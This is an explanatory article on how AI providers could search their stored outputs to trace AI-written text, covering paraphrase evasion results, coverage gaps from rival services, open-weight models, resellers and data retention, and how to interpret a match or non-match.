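# Searching AI Providers' Output Logs for the Source of a Text: Gaps Left by Open-Weight Models and Rival Services

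## How a provider searches its own stored outputs

A company that offers a language model as an online service (a provider) can keep a copy of every text the model writes for its users. To check later whether a text came from its model, the provider can compare it with every entry in this output log and look for a close match in wording or meaning. This check is called log search, though researchers usually call it retrieval-based detection. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide from the American think tank Brookings, lists it as one of the four most prominent approaches to detecting AI content.

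Suppose a student asks a chatbot why almost all boats are painted white and gets back a 300-word essay. The provider's server saves a copy. The student then pastes the essay into a paraphrasing program, which rewords it while keeping roughly the same meaning. "White paint reflects sunlight" becomes "a pale hull throws back the sun's rays", two sentences swap places, and the student hands in the result. A suspicious teacher sends the essay to the provider. The provider looks for the stored text that most resembles it, because almost every sentence has changed and a search for an exact copy would fail. It finds the original answer and measures how close the two texts are. If they are close enough, it reports a match.

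In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, from November 2022, Scott Aaronson asked why OpenAI needed a watermark when it could store everything its GPT model wrote and look texts up. Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with OpenAI, was building such a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider places in a text as the model generates it and that a detector can test for afterwards. He thought the database could work and might prove necessary in high-stakes law enforcement cases. But he worried about privacy, and about text that GPT produced only because it was overwhelmingly likely, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

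A few months later, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built and tested such a search in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. Most of the evidence about its accuracy still comes from their experiments.

### From stored text to reported match

In the basic design, the provider stores every output the model returns. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching each prompt joined with its output, because a user could request an essay a few lines at a time, adding each piece to the next prompt, so that no single output contained much of the essay.

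Next, an encoder turns each stored output into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the content of the text. When a questioned text arrives, the same encoder turns it into a vector too. The search compares that vector with all N vectors in the log and keeps the highest similarity:

$$\text{score} = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \frac{\mathbf{y}' \cdot \mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|}$$

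Here **y′** is the vector of the questioned text and **y**ᵢ is the vector of the i-th stored output. The fraction is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, and it depends only on the angle between the vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. An unaltered copy of a stored output scores exactly 1, and a paraphrase usually scores less. The search uses only the highest score among the stored outputs.

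The provider then reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold, T. Lowering T catches more heavily reworded texts, but it also flags more human-written texts that happen to resemble something in the log. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the search wrongly reports as matches, and recall is the share of logged texts that it still finds after any rewording. To set T, the provider runs a collection of human-written texts through the search, picks the threshold that only (say) 1% of their scores exceed, and then measures recall at that threshold. Krishna and colleagues used 1% throughout, but remarked that even this is probably too high in practice. They could not derive the error rates from the threshold mathematically, as the designer of a watermark can. A provider would have to measure them on its own log, and presumably again as the log grows.

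P-SP, one of the two methods tested for comparing texts, is a neural encoder that averages the vectors of the pieces of a text. Its developers trained it on pairs of paraphrases so that texts with the same meaning get similar vectors even when the words differ. Two random paragraphs from the same book score 0.09 on average, whereas two human translations of the same paragraph score 0.76.

BM25 is much older, a ranking formula from 1990s search engines that counts shared words. A word that is rare in the log adds more to the total than a common one, repeated uses of a word add less and less, and long entries get no advantage from their length alone. BM25 totals have no natural maximum, which makes them awkward to compare with a fixed threshold. So the researchers used BM25 only to pick the best entry, then rescored that pair by plain word overlap: twice the number of shared words, divided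 by the combined length of the two texts. If a 300-word essay and a 280-word stored answer share 180 words, the score is 360/580, or about 0.62. (The cosine formula therefore describes the P-SP version; in the BM25 version the overlap score takes its place.)

BM25 did better than the meaning-based encoder in most of the tests, even though the attack changes words. This is probably because even a thorough rewording leaves names, numbers and technical terms in place, and BM25 gives the most weight to rare words like these.

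### The 2023 experiments

To attack the detectors, Krishna and colleagues trained DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on multiple English translations of foreign novels, treating two translators' versions of the same paragraph as paraphrases. DIPPER has one setting for how many words to change and another for how much to reorder. In the harshest tests, both were set to 60 out of 100. Three teachers and editors checked 60 of its paraphrases, all made with reordering set to zero, and found the meaning equivalent or nearly so in about 81% of their ratings. At the strongest word-changing setting that figure was 70%, so some of the paraphrases in these experiments differed in meaning from their originals.

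For the main comparison, GPT-2 XL, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded, each answered 3,000 how and why questions from a Reddit forum in about 300 tokens per answer (a token is a word or part of one). One model's 3,000 answers formed the log, DIPPER's rewordings of them served as queries, and people's answers to the same questions were used to set the threshold. The table gives the percentage of the most heavily reworded answers that each method caught at a 1% false positive rate.

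| Method | GPT-2 XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log search, BM25 | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Log search, P-SP | 87.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| Watermark | 55.8 | 51.4 | not tested |
| OpenAI's classifier | 32.7 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| DetectGPT | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The watermark in this test randomly splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each token and makes the model more likely to choose green. An unwatermarked 300-token text would contain about 150 green tokens. For a text of n tokens, g of them green, the detector computes z = (g − n/2)/√(n/4), which measures how far the green count is from the count expected by chance. A count of 200 gives a z of about 5.8, which almost never happens by chance, while a count of 160 gives about 1.2, which easily could. The paraphraser replaces words without using the green lists, so its substitutions pull the count back towards half.

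The last two methods in the table look for traits of machine prose. OpenAI trained its classifier on examples of human and AI writing, and withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. DetectGPT checks whether a model assigns a text a markedly higher probability than slightly altered versions of the same text. Both depend on AI prose differing from human prose, and the difference may shrink as models improve. Log search works without this difference because it only checks whether a text is in the log. Krishna and colleagues point out that the quality of the generated text is therefore irrelevant.

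This advantage depends on the log holding the original text. The log in this test held the original of every paraphrase, so the log search figures measure only recall. Recall barely changed when the researchers added 43,000 chatbot responses that users had shared online (97.5%, 97.3% and 95.5% with BM25), or when they pooled the three models' answers in one log.

Log search worked less well in a second version of the test, in which the models continued passages from Wikipedia instead of answering questions. For GPT-3.5, the recall of BM25 fell to 58.8% when DIPPER only changed words and to 37.4% when it also reordered them. P-SP's recall was 65.9% and 49.5%. For the two weaker models, BM25 still found at least 95% of the paraphrases. Krishna and colleagues report these numbers in an appendix and do not explain them. GPT-3.5 may have learned enough of the Wikipedia articles to continue them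 much as the human editors had. The real articles would then have scored high against the log and forced the threshold up. If that is the cause, stronger models would make the problem worse on well-documented subjects. Log search still beat OpenAI's classifier, which caught 15.6%, but its 37.4% recall for GPT-3.5, the most capable model tested, is far below the figures in the table.

### Larger logs and shorter texts

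A log of 3,000 entries is unrealistically small, so the researchers also tested larger logs of text that a T5-XXL model had already generated in the style of either Wikipedia articles or books from Project Gutenberg, the free online library. Each log held up to 15 million outputs. They measured recall on 2,000 paraphrases, again at a 1% false positive rate.

With 1 million entries in the log, BM25 found 98.3% of the Gutenberg paraphrases and 90.0% of the Wikipedia ones. With 15 million, it found 97.3% and 80.4%. The Gutenberg rate barely changed, but the share of Wikipedia paraphrases that the search missed nearly doubled. In a larger log, a human-written text is more likely to resemble some entry by chance. The provider must then raise the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 1%, and the looser paraphrases fall below it. Detection may have fallen more on Wikipedia because encyclopedia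 articles on related subjects share names, dates and stock phrases.

These logs are small next to a commercial provider's. Krishna and colleagues assumed a conservative 5 million queries a day, which comes to almost two billion entries a year, more than a hundred times their largest log. They were optimistic about searching at that scale because long texts seldom coincide by accident and Google already searches more than 100 billion pages. Google is an imperfect comparison, since a search engine only has to rank good pages near the top, not certify that a text has no source in its index. Their suggestion of a date filter looks more useful. A teacher could search only the weeks when an assignment was open, which would leave fewer entries to search and fewer accidental near-matches.

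Storage and computing time are less of a problem. The researchers estimated that ChatGPT produced 5 terabytes of text a month in early 2023, assuming 500 tokens for each of its roughly 2 billion monthly visits. That much text fits on a portable hard disk. One search of the 15-million-entry log took a second on a processor comparable to a laptop's. Searching a month of ChatGPT's output would have taken about 130 seconds on the same machine, and a provider could split the work across many machines.

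Short texts are a harder problem. In a log of 2 million entries, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when the query was only 20 tokens long. Recall rose steeply with query length and began to level off at around 50 tokens. Many product reviews and social media comments are shorter than that, unlike essays and news articles.

Partial copying also lowers the detection rate. In the same log, the rate fell from 100% for whole, unaltered outputs to 86.2% for unaltered halves. It was 68.8% for half of a paraphrased output and 56.1% for queries that mixed paraphrased pieces of two different outputs.

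*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) independently tested the BM25 version of log search. The lead author had also designed the watermark in the table above, so the group had some stake in the comparison, but log search still equalled or beat the watermark on texts reworded by DIPPER or GPT-3.5. It did worse than the watermark when fragments of AI text were pasted into a longer human-written document, so that only 25% or 10% of the words came from the model. Log search scores the document as a whole, so each added human sentence makes it less similar to the stored original. A version of the watermark test that scans for the most suspicious stretch of text did far better. A provider could similarly split the questioned document into passages and search for each one, but each passage would need about 50 tokens and would add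 another chance of a false match.

Rewording a text several times weakens the search further. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that the search's accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%.

### Since 2023

Searches of research published up to December 2026 found no test on a log larger than 15 million entries and no provider that offers log search to the public, though providers may search their logs privately. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that generating a billion ChatGPT responses would cost about $1 million and take a long time under the service's rate limits, so a test at that scale probably needs a provider's own data.

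Researchers have continued to discuss log search. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) rated it as potentially the most accurate detection method wherever the law allows providers to store enough text, and anticipated requests for log access from parties to a court case. Papers from 2026, such as *Findings of the Counter Turing Test*, still mention stored outputs as an effective defense against paraphrasing, citing earlier research.

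The 2023 comparison is dated because the competing methods have since improved. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, scored an AUROC of 0.95 on unaltered AI text and 0.96 on paraphrased text, using 100 texts of each kind. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one. These results show that paraphrasing no longer defeats every detector of this type. But AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a detector with a high value can still miss many texts at a 1% false positive rate, so these scores cannot be compared with the percentages in the table.

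Other detectors remain vulnerable to rewording. *ARB* (2026) cites a finding by Mady and colleagues that trained classifiers, nearly perfect on unaltered ChatGPT answers, lost about 12 to 13 percentage points on translated, summarized or paraphrased versions. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the standard watermark score also still fails under paraphrasing, and proposes scoring short windows of text instead. Log search may well still outperform other detectors on reworded text, at least where the log holds the original, but establishing this would take a new comparison on current models.

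Providers are putting their public effort into watermarks. Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) that future Claude models will watermark their text and that a detection service will follow. Several other major providers are also adding watermarks. Watermarks appeal to providers because checking one takes only a secret key, not an archive of users' conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the check works poorly on short texts and that a complete rewrite removes the watermark. Log search is most useful when a complete rewrite keeps the original meaning.

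### Rival services and open-weight models

Better search would not remove the first two limitations that Krishna and colleagues list. The first is that detection is specific to one API, the interface through which users and programs reach a provider's model. A provider can search only the outputs of its own service, not a rival's log, so it cannot recognize what the rival's model wrote.

The second gap concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Krishna and colleagues gave Meta's LLaMA as their example. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, the developer receives no copy of the text and so has no log to search. Watermarks have much the same weakness, because the provider adds them during generation and someone running the model themselves can leave them out.

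If the student with the boat essay had used a rival chatbot, or a model downloaded to a laptop, the log searched for the teacher's query would not have contained the original. The provider would have compared the essay with answers its model gave other people, found nothing close enough, and reported no match.

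## Which AI-written texts a provider's log does not contain

The boat essay can be in a provider's log only if the provider's computers generated it, the provider saved it, and the copy still exists when the teacher asks. A searcher can identify what a log misses by asking whose computer ran the model, which companies passed the answer on to the user, and which of them saved it and for how long. There are many gaps even when nobody is trying to avoid detection, because people mostly choose a model for its price, out of habit, or because it comes with software they already use.

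### Texts from other companies' computers

The most obvious gap is text from a rival's service, which may well have the essay in its own log. The teacher would need to ask every company whose chatbot the student might have used, and the likely candidates change quickly. Vercel, an American software company, runs AI Gateway, which passes developers' requests to models from many providers. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that three out of four teams using a model there at its peak have moved to another within a month, and that six in ten of the moves are to a different developer. Clubic adds that the gateway exists to make switching easy, so people who use a chat app probably switch less often. A searcher should still list the services that were popular when the text was written, rather than those popular at the time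 of the search.

There may be no single company to ask about text from an open-weight model, because any host can download the model and offer it as a service without the developer receiving the text. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, an American gateway like Vercel's, where more than 60 companies served over 300 models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has its own chat service, but other hosts also run its models, so DeepSeek's log holds only part of what those models write. The same is true of American developers. OpenAI's downloadable models handled 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025, and OpenAI has no copy of what they wrote on other hosts' machines.

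The host may have a copy, but the essay doesn't indicate which host produced it, since they all run the same model. A router's records could narrow the search a little. The OpenRouter records in the study included the time, model, host and token count of each request, but not the text. Records like these might show that an account received a 400-token answer from a certain host on the evening before a deadline, but not what the answer said.

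Some companies also fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on their own data, and release the result under a new name. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* gives the example of Cursor, a coding platform that built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot has no record of a Composer 2 user's code unless its own servers run the model, though Cursor or its host might. Similar models are built into products that few people think of as AI services. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner Anysphere used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. Anyone trying to trace a message from such a company's support assistant would have to start with the company.

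Resellers create a less visible gap. A shadow API is an unofficial service that claims to give access to a well-known company's model. If the reseller forwards each request, the text ends up in that company's log under the reseller's account. A search of the whole log can find it, but a search limited to the student's own account would not. The reseller may instead secretly substitute a cheaper model, and then the named company never receives the request. The student could sincerely say that the essay came from GPT, and OpenAI would still report no match. Only the reseller or whoever ran the substitute could have a record of the text.

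This seems to happen fairly often. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) summarizes an audit by Zhang and colleagues that identified 17 shadow APIs used in 187 research papers. On 45.83% of the endpoints tested (the addresses to which programs send requests), the answers failed a fingerprint check, which tries to infer from a model's responses which model produced them. The check can be wrong, and the figure counts endpoints rather than traffic, so it doesn't show what share of shadow API users got a different model. Still, if researchers could name the wrong model in a published paper, a student's account of where an essay came from also deserves some caution.

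Guan proposes that services attach a digital signature to each response, tying it to the request that produced it. The signature would show which company signed the response, but Guan acknowledges that it would not prove which model's parameters produced it. The signature covers the response's exact content and is sent with the response data, so a student who copies an essay into a word processor does not copy the signature.

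### Texts that the provider did not keep

A provider's log may not contain a text even if the provider's own model wrote it. Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider promises a business customer not to keep the customer's prompts and outputs once it has returned an answer. A hospital or law firm might insist on this to protect confidential material. The agreement may have exceptions, such as for content that an abuse filter flags, so a searcher has to read the terms before assuming that nothing was kept.

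The customer can still keep its own copy. For example, a company might sell a writing assistant that sends requests to a large provider under zero data retention but saves users' drafts so they can return to them. If a student used it to write an essay, the company would have a complete copy, while the provider would have no record of it. A teacher would have to learn that the student used that product before they could find the essay.

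Other texts were in the log once and have since gone, either because the user deleted them or because the provider's retention period ran out. In 2023, as Krishna and colleagues noted, OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days even after a user had opted out of chat history. That figure is now more than three years old and is no guide to current practice. A provider may set different periods for its chat app, its API and its business accounts, and can change any of them, so the searcher needs the terms that applied to the account in question from the day of writing to the day of the search. (A court can also order a provider to keep texts that it would otherwise have deleted.)

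Short retention periods matter a great deal for slow investigations. If a provider keeps texts for R days and students write their essays at an even rate over a term of P days, then a search D days after the end of term can reach this share of them:

$$\frac{R-D}{P} \qquad \text{for } D \le R \le P + D$$

If a provider keeps outputs for 30 days and a term lasts 90, a search on the last day of term covers a third of the essays. A search ten days later covers 22%, and one 30 days after term covers none. A college that waits for marking to finish before asking the provider might therefore search a log that no longer contains any of the essays, however accurate the search is. It could avoid this by submitting essays as they come in.

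### Texts written on a private machine

In every case so far, some company received the text and could have saved it, so a longer retention period or an agreement between companies might close those gaps. But once a user has downloaded an open-weight model to a private machine, it can generate text without a network connection. The site that supplied the model may have a record of the download, but it doesn't receive any of the text the model generates. The program that runs the model might save a chat history on the user's own disk, but the user can delete it at any time.

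A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is an intermediate case. No outsider receives the text, but the company may log it and could search that log if it had a reason to.

Memory is the main limit on which models a laptop can run. A model with N parameters, each stored in b bits, takes up N × b/8 bytes. People who run models at home often compress them to about 4 bits per parameter, which lowers quality somewhat. At that size, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB plus some working space, which fits easily in a laptop with 16 GB. DIPPER, with 11 billion parameters, would need 5.5 GB, and OPT-13B, another model from the 2023 experiments, would need 6.5 GB. Laptops are also fast enough. An ordinary model reads all its parameters from memory to produce each token, so a laptop that can read 100 GB a second gets at most 25 tokens a second from a 4 GB model. A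 300-word essay of about 400 tokens would take at least 16 seconds.

The largest open-weight models are too big to run on a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs about 500 GB of memory even when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, so most people use it through a hosting company, which could keep a log. The texts that leave no company record therefore come mostly from smaller models, which are good enough to write a school essay.

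### Estimating coverage

Coverage is the share of the AI-written texts in question that have an entry in the logs being searched. It depends on whose texts they are. One provider's log might cover most of the AI-written essays at one college and almost none of the customer service messages from a firm that runs its own model.

To estimate it, a searcher can divide the texts by the route that produced them:

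$$C = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Here w_k is the share of the AI-written texts that came by route k, and r_k is the share of those texts that still have an entry in the log on the day of the search. The w_k values add up to 1.

The table describes an imaginary college where students handed in 1,000 AI-written essays in a term and staff can query only one provider, A. The illustrative figures assume that a fifth of the conversations in every chat app were deleted or expired before the search, and that half of the resellers' answers came from A. The last column counts essays that at least one company still has on record, whether or not staff could search that company's log.

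| How the student got the essay (illustrative) | Essays | In A's log | In any company's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chat app | 450 | 360 | 360 |
| A writing tool using A's model with zero data retention | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| A reseller advertising A's model | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Rival chat apps | 300 | 0 | 240 |
| Hosted open-weight models, including fine-tuned ones | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| An open-weight model on the student's own computer | 60 | 0 | 0 |
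| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 695 |

A's log contains 38% of the 1,000 essays, although A's chat app wrote 45% of them. A search with 90% recall would find about 342. Raising recall to 97% would find 27 more, while keeping it at 90% and also searching the rival chat apps' logs would find 216 more. Even if staff could search every company's log, 305 essays would be missing, 60 because they were generated on students' own computers and 245 because companies had not kept them. Under different assumptions, open-weight models could easily account for more of the missing essays than deleted records do, but a college that wants better coverage should look at retention periods as well as at open-weight models.

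The r values are easier to measure. Staff can generate, say, 100 test texts by a given route, wait as long as they would before a real query, and submit them unchanged. Because the wording is unchanged, a text that scores below 1 almost certainly has no entry. If the provider finds 78 of the 100, r is about 78%, give or take 8 percentage points. The true value is probably somewhat lower, because students may well delete their conversations, which staff will not do with the test ones.

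The w values are harder to estimate because they depend on what people do in private. A college's network records show visits to chatbot websites, but not what a student does on a phone connection or with a model running on a laptop. The provider's log doesn't help either, because it contains only texts that came by routes the provider can see. That leaves surveys, which students have good reason not to answer truthfully.

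One partial remedy is a randomized survey that asks students who have used AI for an essay whether the last such essay came from a model on their own computer. Each student secretly tosses a coin and answers "yes" on heads and truthfully on tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that student used a local model. If a share p of all the answers are "yes", the true share is about 2p − 1, so 58% "yes" answers imply 16%. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise. With 400 students, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so anything from 6% to 26% is plausible. Such a survey can show that some students run models locally, but it cannot supply a precise figure for the table.

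### How large the gaps are

When Krishna and colleagues described the open-weight gap in 2023, they noted that most major providers kept their models behind closed APIs. At that time a handful of companies' logs might have covered most AI-written text. Open-weight models have since taken a large share of the traffic that outsiders can measure. On OpenRouter they handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, as Aubakirova and colleagues found. By August 2026, according to Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, they received 60% of the token requests from the United States. (The earlier figure is worldwide, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

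The change was even faster on Vercel's gateway. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and its next monthly report, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, cover the spring and early summer. The August figures come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the September figures come from Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

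| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7% | – | Banyan Hill |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
| June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% | Vercel |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | TechCentral.ie |
| September 2026 | over 71% | about 23% | Banyan Hill |

(TechCentral.ie gives the April share as 13%, which makes little difference to the trend.)

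Using 71% in the coverage table as the share of essays from open-weight models would be a mistake, because gateways mostly serve developers who are building software. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's count excludes developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, on-premises deployments, consumer apps and web products. The count therefore misses a student who types a question into ChatGPT or DeepSeek's own app. The best-known chat apps in Western countries run on closed models, so the gateway figures probably greatly overstate the open-weight share of student essays there.

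Token counts are also a poor substitute for counts of texts. OpenRouter's totals include prompts, answers and the hidden reasoning that some models produce before answering. A coding agent can use millions of tokens without writing a paragraph that anyone would want to trace. Clubic reports that nearly a third of requests on Vercel's gateway now go to models that classify or choose between options and generate no text. In 2025, more than half of the open-weight use on OpenRouter was roleplay and storytelling, which teachers and editors seldom need to check.

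Shares of spending have the opposite bias. They understate the use of open-weight models because those models are cheap. Uren cites per-token prices that differ by up to 30 times between American and Chinese models. A log search requires a count of finished texts by source for the kind of text in question, which neither token counts nor spending figures provide.

In OpenRouter's newest figures, for the week to November 22, 2026, six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. Some Chinese models are closed and many open-weight models come from elsewhere, though news reports often treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as almost the same thing. In the year to November 2025, open-weight models from outside China averaged 13.7% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens, slightly more than the 13.0% for Chinese open-weight models. For a log search, who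 ran the model matters more than which country it came from. If DeepSeek ran the model on its own servers, it could have logged the text, just as OpenAI could with ChatGPT.

Figures for each provider's share of use can go out of date within months. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic received 64% of spending on Vercel's gateway in August 2026, and at least 61% in every month since December. According to Clubic, Vercel's November report put Anthropic at about 32% and OpenAI at nearly 15%. Anyone using the August figure to decide which company's log to search first would have needed to revise it by the end of autumn.

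None of these sources measures private use. Aubakirova and colleagues say that locally hosted models, closed internal systems and enterprise use fall outside their data. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. According to Uren, the committees warned that figures from routers could "drastically understate" the total, because companies can run the models for free on their own machines. For their case studies of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the committees had to gather written submissions, documents and briefings from the companies, access that a teacher or editor does not have.

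Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, bases its review of the field primarily on activity on its own site, but download counts don't show how many texts people generate with the models. One person might download a model and never open it, while another uses it to write a thousand product reviews. Automated systems can fetch the same file again each time they restart, and a company can download a model once and copy it to hundreds of machines. A rising count is still decent evidence that more people are able to run models privately.

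The most honest way to handle local use is to leave it as an unknown. If L is the share of the AI-written texts that came from private machines, and C₀ is the coverage of all the others, then overall coverage is

$$C = (1 - L)\,C_0$$

In the imaginary college, C₀ is 380 out of 940, or about 40%. Coverage is 38% if L is 6%, as in the table. It falls to 32% if L is 20%, and to 20% if students generate half of their AI essays on their own computers.

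## What a match, or the lack of one, shows

A log search shows a teacher whether some stored text resembles the essay closely enough to pass the match threshold. But the teacher needs to know how likely it is that a model wrote the essay. That also depends on how likely AI use was before the search, what share of AI-written text the log covers, and how often the search gives a wrong result.

Let p be the chance before the search that the text is AI-written, c the coverage, r the recall and f the false positive rate. An AI-written text has an entry in the log with probability c, and the search then finds that entry with probability r. A text without an entry may still match somebody else's text by accident. If this happens as often as it does with human-written texts, an AI-written text matches with probability

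$$m = c\,r + (1-c)\,f$$

and a human-written text matches with probability f. So a share pm of all the texts submitted are AI-written and match, and a share (1 − p)f are human-written and match. Dividing the AI-written matches by all the matches gives the chance that a matching text is AI-written:

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)f}$$

The same division among the texts that do not match gives

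$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{no match}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose recall is 90%, the false positive rate is 1% and the log covers 30% of AI-written essays. Then m is 0.27 + 0.007, or 0.277. If the teacher initially put the chance of AI use at 50%, a match raises it to 0.1385/(0.1385 + 0.005), or about 96.5%. No match lowers it only to about 42%. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

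| Chance of AI origin before the search | Coverage | After a match | After no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 30% | 96.5% | 42.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 98.8% | 12.7% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 59.3% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 95% | 81.8% | 0.8% |

With no coverage, m equals f, so AI-written and human-written texts match equally often and the search result doesn't change the probability that a text is AI-written. At 30% coverage, about 72% of AI-written essays would fail to match, so the lack of a match is very weak evidence that a student wrote the essay.

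A non-match is more useful when the allegation is narrow. In the imaginary college, provider A's log still held 80% of the essays that A's chat app wrote, but only 38% of all the AI-written essays. If the teacher suspects A's chat app in particular, and the only alternative is that the student wrote the essay, the relevant coverage is 80%. A non-match then lowers the probability that the app wrote the essay from 50% to about 22%.

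The lower half of the table applies to a college that screens every essay. Of 1,000 essays, 50 are AI-written, and 15 of those are in the log. The search finds 13 or 14 of the 15, but it also wrongly matches 9 or 10 of the 950 human-written essays, so about two in five of the students it flags are innocent. A teacher who asks about a single essay because the student could not explain it starts from a higher p, so the same match is much stronger grounds for suspicion.

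### Errors in the inputs

A rough estimate of coverage is usually enough to interpret a match. Starting from an even chance, a match raises the probability to 95% at 20% coverage and to 97% at 38%. A match becomes doubtful only when coverage is tiny. At 1% coverage it raises the probability only to 65%, because accidental matches are then about as common as real ones.

Krishna and colleagues checked their false positive rate by setting the threshold on a random half of their human-written texts and testing it on the other half, where the rate came out between 0.8% and 1.2%. The 59% in the table would be 64% at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would raise the figure to 93% if recall stayed the same, but a stricter threshold would also miss more paraphrases.

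A college could measure the rate of false matches on its own students' writing by searching the logs for essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used old application essays this way to check two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Both had low false positive rates when the researchers counted only essays labeled "AI". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results. An examiner should therefore set the threshold and decide what counts as a match before running the search.

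Old essays are an imperfect test of log search, though, because they answer old questions. A search for an honest essay on this year's question would compare it with all the answers that other students requested on the same subject. When Krishna and colleagues pooled three models' answers to each question in one log, BM25's recall barely changed, but P-SP's recall for the most heavily reworded GPT-2 XL answers fell from 87.7% to 75.4%, because the extra answers raised the threshold. A commercial log might hold thousands of answers to a popular homework question, so the test texts should include human answers to the same question.

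### When the log contains the text but the model did not compose it

A human-written text can match because it really is in the log, most commonly because someone asked a chatbot to edit it. The formulas leave this out, since they count every match with a human-written text as an accident. According to the United Nations University, two-thirds of the writing requests in a study of ChatGPT asked it to modify, edit or translate the user's own text. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant M365 Copilot Chat, found that editing text made up almost a quarter of all use. A student who writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar leaves a near copy of it in the log. If the provider searches prompts joined with outputs, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, the essay will match even if the student only asked for comments.

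Chatbot proofreading can matter far more than accidental resemblance. Suppose one honest student in ten had provider A's chatbot proofread the essay, and the search finds 90% of those essays. The share of human-written essays that match is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 9.9%, almost ten times the measured false positive rate of 1%. At 30% coverage, a match then raises an even chance that the essay was AI-written to only 74%, and a 5% chance to 13%. Testing the search on essays from before ChatGPT would not reveal the problem, since nobody could have asked ChatGPT to proofread them when they were written.

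When a text matches a logged output, the prompt usually shows whether the model composed it. If the user asked for 300 words on why boats are white, the model composed the answer. If the prompt already contains most of the essay, the model edited or repeated it. To check this, the provider has to store prompts, keep them separate from outputs in the index, and let somebody read a private conversation, including its earlier turns. A prompt that contains the essay shows only that the text existed before this model received it, so the student may have got it from another chatbot.

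Someone can also deliberately plant a match for a human-written text in the log. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a teacher who asks a model to paraphrase an innocent student's essay. The provider stores the paraphrase, and a later search matches the student's original to it. In their experiments this worked every time, even though the person planting the match had no access to the log.

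Timestamps are the best check for a planted entry, because an entry made after the essay existed cannot be its source. The provider already records the time of each request, so the check takes it almost no extra work. The author has more to do, because they must prove when the essay existed with a submission receipt, a dated email or a document's version history. The date of the earliest draft matters more than the submission date, since an accuser who saw a draft could plant an entry before the essay was submitted. The examiner should also ask for every entry above the threshold, not just the closest, because an older entry with a lower score could be a genuine source.

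Krishna and colleagues recommend that providers return only a yes or no, to protect other users' conversations. But a yes alone leaves out the date and prompt of the matching output, so a provider that follows this advice would have to check both itself before answering.

### Memorized text

A model may also recite something that a person wrote. Krishna and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address, which a search would report as model output once the model had recited it to a user. Similarly, if a student and a model have both copied the same web page, the student's essay matches the log even though the student never used the model.

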